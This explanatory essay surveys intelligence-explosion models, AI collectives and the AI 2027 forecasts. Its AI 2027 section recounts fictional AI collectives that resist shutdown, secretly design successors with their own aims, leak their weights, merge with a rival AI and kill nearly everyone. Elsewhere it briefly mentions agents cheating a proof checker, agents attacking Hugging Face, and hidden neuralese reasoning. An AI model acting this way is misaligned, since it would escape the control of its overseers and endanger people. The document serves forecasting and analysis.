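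*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies. The estimate is based on how companies responded as computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If they used many more chips per researcher, the two are good substitutes. In the main model, chips and researchers are good substitutes, so an explosion driven by software alone looks possible. In the second model, where experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, σ is close to zero, and extra artificial researchers achieve very little without more chips.

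The two results can't both be right, and Whitfill and Wu had too little data on wages and computing to decide between them. Which is right depends on how much researchers can learn about a large system from a small experiment. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and better research might extend this. But some methods that work in a small model may fail in a large one. Agents doing research would also compete with their own experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

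Over a longer period, the hardware can change too. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, and it may help to design better ones. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson and others, 2026) models several areas of research that help one another. Cunningham and colleagues explain the mathematics. Suppose, for example, that a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7 percent and hardware research by 0.4 percent, and that a 1 percent improvement in hardware speeds up hardware research by 0.7 percent and software research by 0.4 percent. Alone, each field falls short of the 1 percent speedup it needs to sustain itself. But if both improve by 1 percent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, which is enough for progress to accelerate.

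Davidson and others find that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. This route is slower than one through software alone, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Outsiders can also see it more easily, and local opposition can stop it. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of such opposition.

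### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) attacks the growth assumptions behind the claim that self-improving machines will soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Genewein and colleagues cite him for the point that sustained hyperbolic growth, as in the λ = 0.6 column, is a strong assumption.

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, as they have in chip-making, where maintaining the old rate of progress has taken many more researchers than it once did. Economists who model an explosion accept this and include β in their equation to account for it. They reply that chip-makers had to recruit those extra researchers, whereas better AI software adds to the supply of researchers itself. Whether that supply grows fast enough to offset the growing difficulty depends on r, so the objection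 is strong if r is 0.8 and much weaker if it is 1.9.

Thorstad next argues that a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part. Economists have included this limit in their models too, and the answer depends on σ and on how quickly AI takes over the slow parts. Cunningham and colleagues partly agree with Thorstad. They expect "growth spurts", in which AI greatly improves one part of model training and progress then stalls on another part that it can't help with.

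Thorstad also argues that physical limits rule out endless growth. Ord answers that a model can be useful without being true for ever. Exponential growth describes the early spread of an epidemic well, even though the epidemic eventually runs out of people to infect. This is a fair defence of the equation, but it doesn't show that the limits are far away.

The objection about intelligence itself is more difficult. Exponential increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Thorstad concludes that even rapid growth in hardware or software might raise intelligence slowly. But whether a gain counts as slow depends on the scale. In chess, a gain of 200 rating points roughly triples a player's odds against a given opponent, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds.

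Cunningham and colleagues ask how much extra research a better model makes possible and how much that research improves the next model. The product of the two is the same whether they measure capability by an index or by the exponential of that index, so they don't have to choose the right scale. Steady gains on a benchmark could therefore go with a strong feedback loop or a weak one.

Thorstad's remaining argument is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He is right that the evidence is weak, since the estimates of r come from a few fields over a few years and the estimates of σ contradict each other. This is good reason to doubt confident predictions of an explosion. But the same evidence is consistent with values of r well above 1, so it gives little reason to be confident that no explosion will occur.

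### Practice in the real world

Even a successful loop might produce AI systems that are better only at AI research. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research won't quickly lead to a system superintelligent at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated data centre of artificial researchers to keep raising its test scores without gaining the abilities the tests are supposed to measure.

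He begins by arguing that AI systems become good at what they get to practise, and that they practise programming on an enormous store of actual programs. For most jobs, the written record contains descriptions and advice instead of the work itself, so training a model on it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Books about politicians, for example, don't record the thousands of decisions that win an election.

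One reply to Reed is that future systems will learn from far fewer examples. He answers that many tasks have no examples at all, so learning more efficiently wouldn't help. Another reply is that developers can simulate the missing experience. Reed answers that a simulator must already contain the facts the system is supposed to learn. Nobody can simulate how customers will respond to a new product if the customers haven't decided yet. He takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring out knowledge that no central planner could collect.

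The third reply is that systems in the data centre could invent a general method of learning on the job, then use it to learn everything else very quickly once they left. Reed doubts that anyone could tell a good method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to try it on. This seems the weakest of his answers. Researchers can test learning methods on unfamiliar games, programming languages and scientific data, and a method that works on all of them might also work in an office. People who learn quickly at school often learn quickly at work.

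Connected copies could also gather experience faster than Reed's argument implies, since a million instances working in different companies would collect a million days of it every day. But even a million copies would have to wait five years to learn how patients are doing five years after an operation.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They separate the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so they could accelerate while the broad ones don't. Progress in mathematics and software might speed up while progress in medicine or management continued at about the present rate. They think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration everywhere, but add that a narrow system might happen to discover a much more efficient way of learning,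 which would spread the gains more widely.

### How fast the loop is running now

Cunningham and colleagues also try to work out whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The calculation multiplies three quantities:

1. how much a given increase in research effort improves the efficiency of AI software
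2. how much a given improvement in efficiency raises the index
3. how much each extra point on the index increases research effort.

The estimate for the first is 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year. The estimate for the second, judging from past models, is about 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort, which takes an increase of about 15 percent per point.

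Nobody has measured the third quantity directly, so they estimate it roughly from reports by Anthropic's staff. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, staff surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report released with the model) said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. Staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold.

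On this basis, Cunningham and colleagues judge that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. Making staff faster also doesn't speed up research in proportion, because much of research is waiting for experiments.

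Other uncertainties could change the result. If efficiency has been improving tenfold a year, as one cited estimate suggests, the first quantity is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which the fourfold figure would exceed. But research effort may now be growing much faster than the calculation assumes, because laboratories are using far more computing power to run coding agents. That would lower the first quantity and raise the threshold. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and agents.

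Cunningham and colleagues expect the third quantity to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because neither early model was useful to them. Chan and colleagues also say that the threshold hasn't been reached and that newer systems are probably approaching it, but they cite the same calculation, so this is not an independent finding.

Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. Similarly, Naam interprets the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). Yet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

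The disagreement is partly about definitions. Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, with AI helping to build its successors, has clearly started. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger claim. A laboratory could double its pace once by adopting better agents and then continue at the new speed without accelerating further. Showing that acceleration sustains itself would require the pace to keep rising without continual increases in chips and staff, and both are still growing quickly.

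## One mind or a society of many

An observer could describe the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform as 30,000 workers or as parts of one system. Workers with separate aims can compete, bargain and report on one another, whereas a single agent uses everything it controls to pursue one set of aims. A collective is a hivemind if it acts as one agent, and philosophers have worked out an account of what that requires in human groups.

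### When a group counts as an agent

Genewein and colleagues base their account of AI collectives on *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. They define an agent as something that has representations of how things are and motivations about how things should be, and that can act to make the world match those motivations. Their simplest example is a small robot that patrols a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. A group is itself an agent if it meets these conditions as a group. A company can meet them through its accounts, plans and staff, but a crowd running for the same exit doesn't, even though everyone in it wants the same thing.

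The hard part is giving a group coherent representations. Suppose three agents have repaired a bank's payroll software and vote on whether its results are correct (P), whether it is secure (Q), and whether both are true, which would make it fit to release (P and Q).

| | Correct (P) | Secure (Q) | Fit to release (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
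| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the discursive dilemma, a group that decides by majority vote contradicts itself even though each member is consistent. For example, most agents may judge a program correct and most may judge it secure, while most deny that it is both. Adding voters can make a contradiction more likely. Suppose each agent has a 60 percent chance of judging the program correct and, independently, a 60 percent chance of judging it secure. A group of three then contradicts itself about 12 percent of the time. A group of a thousand almost always does, because about 600 agents judge the program correct and about 600 judge it secure, but only about 360 judge it both. Copies that always answer alike avoid the problem, but asking more than one of them adds no information.

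List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it allows members any consistent set of views, weighs them equally and settles every proposition in the same way. A group therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements. It can let a lead agent make the decisions, which abandons equal weight. Or it can vote only on P and Q and deduce the rest, in which case it declares the software fit to release although two of its three members think otherwise. List and Pettit regard this gap as a mark of real group agency, because the members' views on a question aren't enough to work out the group's view on it.

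So to be one agent, a network needs a way to notice and repair conflicts among its judgments, and it needs aims that belong to the whole. Links and votes alone are not enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had similar aims and acted together, but they had no settled way to decide what the group as a whole believed.

A shared record gives separate agents part of what they need to work as one. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), pairs of agents with private priorities talked, and each agent then had to say what its partner believed about that agent's priorities. The answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5 percent of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2 percent of the time. Both agents seem to have relied on a shared understanding of the conversation, without independently understanding the priorities behind it. Two agents could therefore agree about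 what was said and still want different things.

Agreement is an equally poor sign of unity. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes groups of models discussing a logic puzzle about cards. When the experimenters altered the puzzle so that models couldn't rely on a memorised answer, models in reasoning mode still converged, mostly on wrong answers. On the original puzzle, hiding the other members' answers barely reduced agreement, because the models were alike and agreed without any group process.

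Even if a network did act as one agent, it might not be one conscious subject. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015) that the United States has most of the features that materialists usually cite as grounds for consciousness, such as taking in information, monitoring itself and responding flexibly to its surroundings. People may resist the idea only because the country's parts are scattered and are themselves conscious. He offered this as a consequence materialists should face, not as a proven fact, and some theories of consciousness rule out one conscious being inside another. In a 2023 paper, he and Sophie Nelson considered a mind spread over many closely communicating bodies, like one in Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*. They argue that such a mind might be neither definitely one subject nor definitely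 many. If they are right, there may be no exact number of minds in a network of AI systems.

### The case for a single collective

The best-known argument over whether one system would pull away from all others took place between Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated again live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected a "FOOM", which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him defining as a fast, local jump in capability. He meant a jump over weeks or hours that would leave one system far smarter than anything else around.

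He gave several reasons and thought any one of them might be enough. Computers that do research on computers could speed up their own progress. Human brains are very similar to chimpanzee brains and only about four times the size, yet people are vastly more capable, so a modest improvement in a mind's design or hardware might have enormous effects. He admitted that he wouldn't find these slogans convincing without the detailed argument behind them.

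In *True Sources of Disagreement* and the exchanges printed with it, Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson treated AIs as sealed boxes, like cheap and plentiful people. He thought the important changes would begin when someone opened the box and altered what was inside. An AI could enlarge its own brain, redesign itself, watch all its investments at once and read the source code of its advisers. Human managers can do none of this, which is why they spend so much on supervision.

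Nick Bostrom calls the possible result a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *Superintelligence*, he gives internal distrust as one reason a power with a decisive advantage might not use it to take control. People who plot to seize power have to worry that a smaller faction will then overthrow them. An AI made up of copies with the same final goals faces much less risk from its own members.

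The combined argument starts with one developer getting slightly ahead. Its AI copies have the same weights, so a useful discovery can go to all of them, and the developer doesn't have to share profits with them. The copies put their gains into further research. How much a lead is worth then depends on the speed of progress. A six-month lead makes a developer's systems 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. The groups of research copies in the AI 2027 scenario, which the next section covers, follow this logic.

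*Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, notes that a world with little collaboration before the transition could still end up with a singleton afterwards, if the winner of the race takes control. The existence of competing laboratories today therefore doesn't refute Bostrom. Yudkowsky didn't think safety depended on the number of AIs, and feared that many separate ones "would have no trouble coordinating" to cut people out of their own legal system.

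This last claim needs more support than he gave it there. An AI that reads another system's code could learn whether that system will keep a promise, but the two still have to agree on what to promise. Even AIs that trust each other completely can disagree over who gets two-thirds of the chips. AIs built by rival companies for rival purposes face that dispute, which copies with a common goal avoid.

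### The case for a society

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the picture of one titanic mind is "almost certainly wrong" in its most basic assumption, because intelligence is fundamentally social. They argue that earlier leaps came from new ways of connecting minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

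They expect the next leap to involve eight billion people and, eventually, trillions of AI agents in changing combinations. An agent with a hard problem might start copies of itself, give each a different part and combine the results, and each copy might do the same with its part. They therefore want designers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A court, for example, works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. They also propose that governments run AI systems to audit the AI systems of companies and other branches of government.

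Their main experimental evidence is *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study that two of the three helped to write. It examined what models write to themselves before they answer. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two models that had learned to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models, including close relatives of both. Another model then searched the text for features of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint and open disagreement. R1 asked and answered its own questions about 35 percentage points more often than its ordinary relative, after allowing for the length of the text. In one chemistry problem, the judging model identified five voices, including a sceptical checker.

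Such a judge might detect voices that aren't there. To test the judge, Kim, Lai and colleagues removed the speakers' names from transcripts of real debates. It assigned words to the right speaker 82 percent of the time with two speakers and 69 percent with four. This shows that the judge can tell real people apart reasonably well, but not that the voices in a model's reasoning are separate in the same way.

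In a smaller model, with 8 billion weights, they also found a pattern of activations that goes with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model played a number game. In one round, the model had to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which it could do with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent and made the model's reasoning more like a conversation. Weakening it made the reasoning less so but lowered accuracy only to 23.8 percent, so inner debate apparently contributed little to the model's original ability.

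Training gave similar results. When a model with 3 billion weights was rewarded for correct answers and the right format, its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 percent. Questions and disagreements also became more frequent, although nothing rewarded them directly. Models first trained on written dialogues improved faster than models first trained on monologues with correct answers. With one base model, the dialogue version scored 40 percent after 150 steps, compared with about 18 percent for the monologue version. With the other base model, the version without dialogue training eventually caught up.

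This is good evidence that something conversational can help small models with a number puzzle. Evans and colleagues go further, claiming that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. But the direct interventions were all on small models, and the evidence for large ones is statistical. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) gives a reason for caution, since the behaviours that reasoning training amplifies were not the ones that best predicted correct answers. On several tests, reasoning models did well because they recovered from their mistakes two to three times as often as ordinary models, and a single person can also recover from mistakes by double-checking her work.

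The study also fits the opposing picture, of a single mind, better than Evans and colleagues suggest. All the voices came from one set of weights and shared one context, and the model gave one answer. A unified AI could hold any number of internal debates without becoming a society in any sense that matters to a government. Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating such a discussion.

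A different argument for societies is that a large enough group of ordinary agents could in theory match a lone "super-agent" with perfect knowledge, as *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) suggests. Results like this depend on the agents making largely independent errors, but AI models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Trade and services

Hanson's case against Yudkowsky was economic and doesn't depend on any theory of how minds reason. He wrote that AIs might buy and sell parts of minds as well as copy themselves. If one firm builds a better memory module, others can buy it, just as carmakers buy better brakes from a supplier. The improvement then spreads through trade, and its inventor gets rich without taking over the world. Hanson still expected fast change, and guessed that the economy would take between a week and a month to double.

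He added that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures cooperate. Such creatures might need to spend somewhat more on policing, but a world economy could survive that. Yudkowsky describes Hanson as expecting existing law to protect people, because AIs that broke it would risk their own legal protection. This works only while AIs gain more from keeping that law than from replacing it, and a small group of AIs with most of the world's wealth might write a new one.

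Hanson later narrowed the dispute to "lumpiness", the extent to which progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. A team that makes a large enough advance can leap ahead. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he argues from research on innovation in general that most of the value comes from many small advances, so he sees little reason to expect one team to get far ahead.

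K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, reached a similar conclusion by considering the tasks AI systems would do. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of the services develop new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, and improve themselves, yet none would need long-term goals of its own. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) classes this as an argument about the lumpiness of tasks, and his own as one about the lumpiness of innovations.

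Drexler was right that companies would sell AI as a service and have it do limited jobs. But developers do this by training one very large general model at great expense, then adapting it with prompts, tools and some further training. Many readers took his report to mean that each kind of task would have its own separately trained system. The translator and the circuit designer may instead be two instances of the same model. They can still have separate jobs and customers, but a flaw or hidden aim in the weights would be in both.

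### Mixed forms

Genewein and colleagues don't expect one kind of organisation to prevail in every situation. They ask which kinds will arise where, and how people could influence the result through the rules that agents operate under. One possibility is the fully automated corporation, which would be a group agent in List and Pettit's sense because its representations and aims differ from those of its members. Another is an economy of agents that use prices and auctions to divide up work, and whose overall behaviour no participant understands. They also mention Marcus Hutter's idea of minds that live in a virtual world and care about the physical one mainly as a source of computing power.

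The first two possibilities easily combine. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying the result from outside. Copies that coordinate easily would lower the cost of organising work inside, so AI firms could grow much larger than human ones. But software agents also make it cheaper to find suppliers, compare offers and write contracts, which favours buying from outside. Under Coase's argument, either effect could be larger. A likely intermediate result is a small number of huge, tightly unified firms that trade with one another.

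A society of many minds can still have one ruler. Bostrom defines a singleton by who makes the final decisions, so a world government with billions of quarrelling citizens would qualify. Evans and colleagues write mainly about what intelligence is made of. Both could be right if a vast society of varied agents answered to a single company. Evans and colleagues recommend checks and balances to prevent this, which would be unnecessary if having many minds guaranteed many centres of power.

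### Do the gains stay with one developer?

Whether a leader pulls away depends on how much of its progress rivals can copy, buy or rediscover. The historical evidence is mixed. Genewein and colleagues report that AI algorithms became more efficient largely through many small changes, which supports Hanson. But the experiments by Gundlach and others, described in the previous section, point to very lumpy innovation. Most of the gain the researchers could explain came from one change, replacing an older network design with the transformer, on which today's language models are based.

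Google researchers invented the transformer, but they published it in 2017 and other companies built on it, so Google didn't gain a permanent lead. This shows that a big discovery can spread quickly when its owner lets it, but it is much weaker evidence about discoveries that a company's own AI agents make in secret. Some knowledge would still leak, because employees change jobs and rivals can train their models on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. A leading company could reduce these leaks by keeping its best systems for internal use, but it would give up the income from selling them.

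Whether leaks matter depends on the speed of progress, because a six-month delay in copying an advance leaves rivals much further behind when progress is fast. The dispute about unity therefore depends partly on the unresolved dispute about acceleration. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, draws the same connection in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025). He suggests that without recursive self-improvement, the result might be "AI polytheism", in which perhaps trillions of AIs compete in some kind of balance.

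### Does specialisation beat uniformity?

If a thousand different specialists do better work than a thousand copies of one system, a society seems to have the advantage. The experiments in earlier sections give some support to the idea that specialists do better, although Genewein and colleagues think today's collectives gain mostly from working in parallel.

Even strong evidence for specialisation wouldn't show that power will be spread out. A single developer can train a thousand specialists from one base model and give them all the same final goal, much as a hospital employs surgeons and radiologists under one management. Genewein and colleagues suggest that specialisation could encourage group agency, because specialists depend on one another and have to coordinate. Specialisation would favour separate agents with separate owners only if the useful differences were hard to produce within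 one company. Such differences might include experience from serving different customers, who can refuse to let their data leave, and the habit of questioning assumptions that everyone in a company takes for granted.

### Do copies keep the same aims?

A unified collective also has to stay unified. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital storage makes this far easier than it is for people. Error correction and many backups in different places could preserve a set of values for millions or even billions of years. A preserved AGI could also answer questions about how its values apply to new situations.

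But error correction protects only the file, and an agent's behavior also depends on its context. In Google DeepMind's experiment with a faulty proof checker, some agents cheated and others protested, although all had the same weights and instructions. Agents with identical files therefore don't always act as one, though these may still have had the same deepest aims.

The danger should be greater for copies that go on learning. A copy that works in a hospital for a year and one that works on a trading floor would end up with different weights, and subliminal learning shows that training can pass on traits nobody meant to teach. Resetting them, as Shulman proposed, would also erase what they had learned. The owner could instead merge their lessons and test the result before sending it out again. A large collective could tolerate a few failures. If one copy in 10,000 turned against the rest,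 a million copies would contain 100 rebels and 999,900 others that might stop them. But if the cause was something all the copies had read or learned, they might all turn at once.

Hanson points out that a society of AIs doesn't protect against changing values either. An AI designed to keep its values fixed prevents drift in the world as a whole only if it is the main AI. With many AIs at similar levels, preventing drift would take strong global governance, which he doesn't expect soon.

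### The analogy with evolution

Evans and colleagues rest much of their case on history, particularly the "major transitions" that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described in the 1990s. In several of these transitions, things that once reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells merged into complex ones, and single cells became the cells of animals and plants.

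Most of these cases ended in a new individual, which makes them harder to use as evidence for a society. An animal's cells cooperate without negotiating, largely because they descend from one fertilised egg and are nearly identical genetically. A cell that helps the body therefore helps its own genes. Copies of one model are even more alike, so this part of the analogy, taken on its own, favours the single collective.

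Human society is the transition that best fits the argument of Evans and colleagues, and most of their examples come from it. People who share a language still have their own children and interests, so a city remains a collection of agents. But part of the evidence is disputed. The essay says that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. In 2017, DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did. Brain size is only a rough measure of intelligence, but the original argument about group size relied on it too. Better brains also mattered, since chimpanzees live in groups but have never developed writing.

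The biological cases suggest checking whether the members can survive and multiply on their own. An instance inside a company's laboratory normally runs only as long as the company gives it chips, and the company decides which model to copy next. In that respect it resembles a cell in a body. Agents that earned money, rented their own computers and paid for their own copies would be much more like citizens of a city, even if they all began with the same weights.

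## Forecasts and how they have fared

Many of the people who developed these ideas gave dates, so readers can check part of what they expected. Whether a forecast came true depends on what the forecaster counted as success. For example, an AI system that writes better software than its makers could satisfy one forecast and fall far short of another.

### The early dates

In a passage that Vinge later quoted, Good called it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no machine that existed in 2000 came close.

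Vinge expected the Singularity to arrive between 2005 and 2030. It could still arrive in that period, since AI systems that assist human researchers don't yet meet his description. He also wrote that if the Singularity was never going to happen, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design of better hardware, and computers would stay powerful without ever "waking up". Processor clock speeds did stall around 2005, but engineers kept raising total computing power by running many processors side by side, and AlphaEvolve now helps to design Google's chips. The levelling-off Vinge described hasn't happened, although that doesn't mean the Singularity will arrive by 2030.

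Moravec, in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), expected machines to surpass people "in mind and body" in about fifty years, or around 2045. He divided most of that time into four generations of general-purpose robots, each with roughly 30 times the computing power of the one before. Robots of 2000 to 2010 would move around buildings and handle everyday objects with the brainpower of a reptile. Those of the 2010s would learn from reward and punishment, and those of the 2020s would rehearse tasks in simulation. In the 2030s, robots would reason as well as people and design their own successors.

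Moravec was too cautious about hardware. He thought a human-level robot would need 30 trillion instructions a second, and a single leading AI chip now performs roughly a quadrillion simple operations a second, though the two units aren't quite equivalent. He was also wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive. The home robot that people bought in the 2000s was a vacuum cleaner, and systems that prove theorems and write software arrived before robots that can tidy any kitchen.

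Paul and Cox's publisher gave no exact date, saying only that the prediction would come true within the lifetime of many people alive in 1996. Someone born that year could easily live until 2080, so the prediction can't be proved wrong for decades.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

The most detailed forecast of a networked, self-improving collective is *AI 2027* (2025), a largely month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster. They drew on trends in computing and AI performance, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

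In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain begins updating the weights of its model Agent-2 every day in January 2027, using data that the previous day's version produced. By March, thousands of Agent-2 copies have helped to invent Agent-3, which can think in "neuralese", meaning that it feeds its activations back into itself instead of writing out its reasoning as text. The agents in LatentMAS do something similar.

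Its long-term memory also consists of lists of numbers instead of notes. Some memory banks serve a single task, while others serve every agent that works for the same person or company, or does the same type of job, so one programming agent can use what another stored. OpenBrain also trains the copies to work in teams. It gives a thousand copies some chips and a research problem, and rewards them according to how impressive their results are.

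| Date in the story | System | Copies | Thinking speed compared with a person | Pace of algorithmic research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 30 times | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | not stated | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | about 50 times | about 50 times |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | 400,000 | not stated | not stated |

The pace of research rises far less than the amount of labour. In March, the Agent-3 copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This only quadruples the pace, because coding is just one part of research and experiments need chips. In June, OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its computing power to run its artificial researchers and 25 percent for their experiments.

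The copies gradually come to act as one body. By June they form a corporation inside OpenBrain, with its own divisions and managers. By September, when staff say that Agent-4 did something, they mean all the copies together. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, which happens constantly in ordinary research, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence, much as human organisations do. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call it a superorganism, as Shulman did. The collective secretly designs its successor to serve its own aims, which differ from OpenBrain's.

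*AI 2027* has two endings. In the "race" ending, an oversight committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. By November, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a global memory bank and work as a "near-perfect hive mind". In 2029, Agent-5 and its Chinese rival agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the "slowdown" ending to show how people might keep control.

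The final step to a hivemind has little effect on the story's dates. OpenBrain has a superhuman AI researcher by August, three months before Agent-5 exists. The time between milestones is based on estimates of how long human researchers would take and how much AI would speed up their work. A less unified workforce of equal ability might therefore keep to much the same schedule.

Some of the story's details about the collective can already be compared with real events. The story describes large organisations of Agent-2 copies as not very effective and puts team training in spring 2027. By September 2026, OpenAI was already training some models alongside other agents and had announced that 10,000 agents had solved a mathematical problem together. The forecast about neuralese is less certain. The authors acknowledged that the first AI systems to automate AI research might still reason in readable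 English, which would make hidden aims much easier to notice. METR could read the reasoning of the July 2026 agents because it was in readable English.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project's sequel to its *AI 2027*, changes the assumption that one company leads by putting two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. At the Chinese company DeepCent, it reaches an agreement with the resident model, Deep-1. To prevent betrayal, the two combine hundreds of thousands of instances of both into a single entity, in something like a corporate merger. Meanwhile, OpenBrain locks the memory bank that Agent-4's copies use, to stop them communicating secretly.

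In this version, two AI systems merge despite their different aims and the competition between their makers, because neither trusts the people around it. The sequel keeps the original dates for easier comparison, and suggests that events could unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035. It gives no probability for the merger, so it shows how competing systems might combine but not how likely they are to do so.

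### Grading the scenario

When Kokotajlo and his co-authors published, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought an event had an even chance of happening, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that the timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that adding detail makes any particular story less likely.

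In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead graded the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and judged that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the story's speed. The early 2026 chapter on automated coding had held up well, but the mid-2026 chapter had not, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort. They also thought Anthropic and OpenAI had weaker security than the story had given OpenBrain. Their biggest error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI, although they suspected that the survey they had chosen was a poor measure.

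The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In July 2025 it pushed back its median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. It later switched to a slightly easier milestone, the automated coder, which is reached when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

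By August they preferred to base the date on "coding uplift", the number of times faster that AI makes engineers. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

months remaining = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would move the date to November 2027, while a current uplift of only 1.2 would move it to May 2029. A METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

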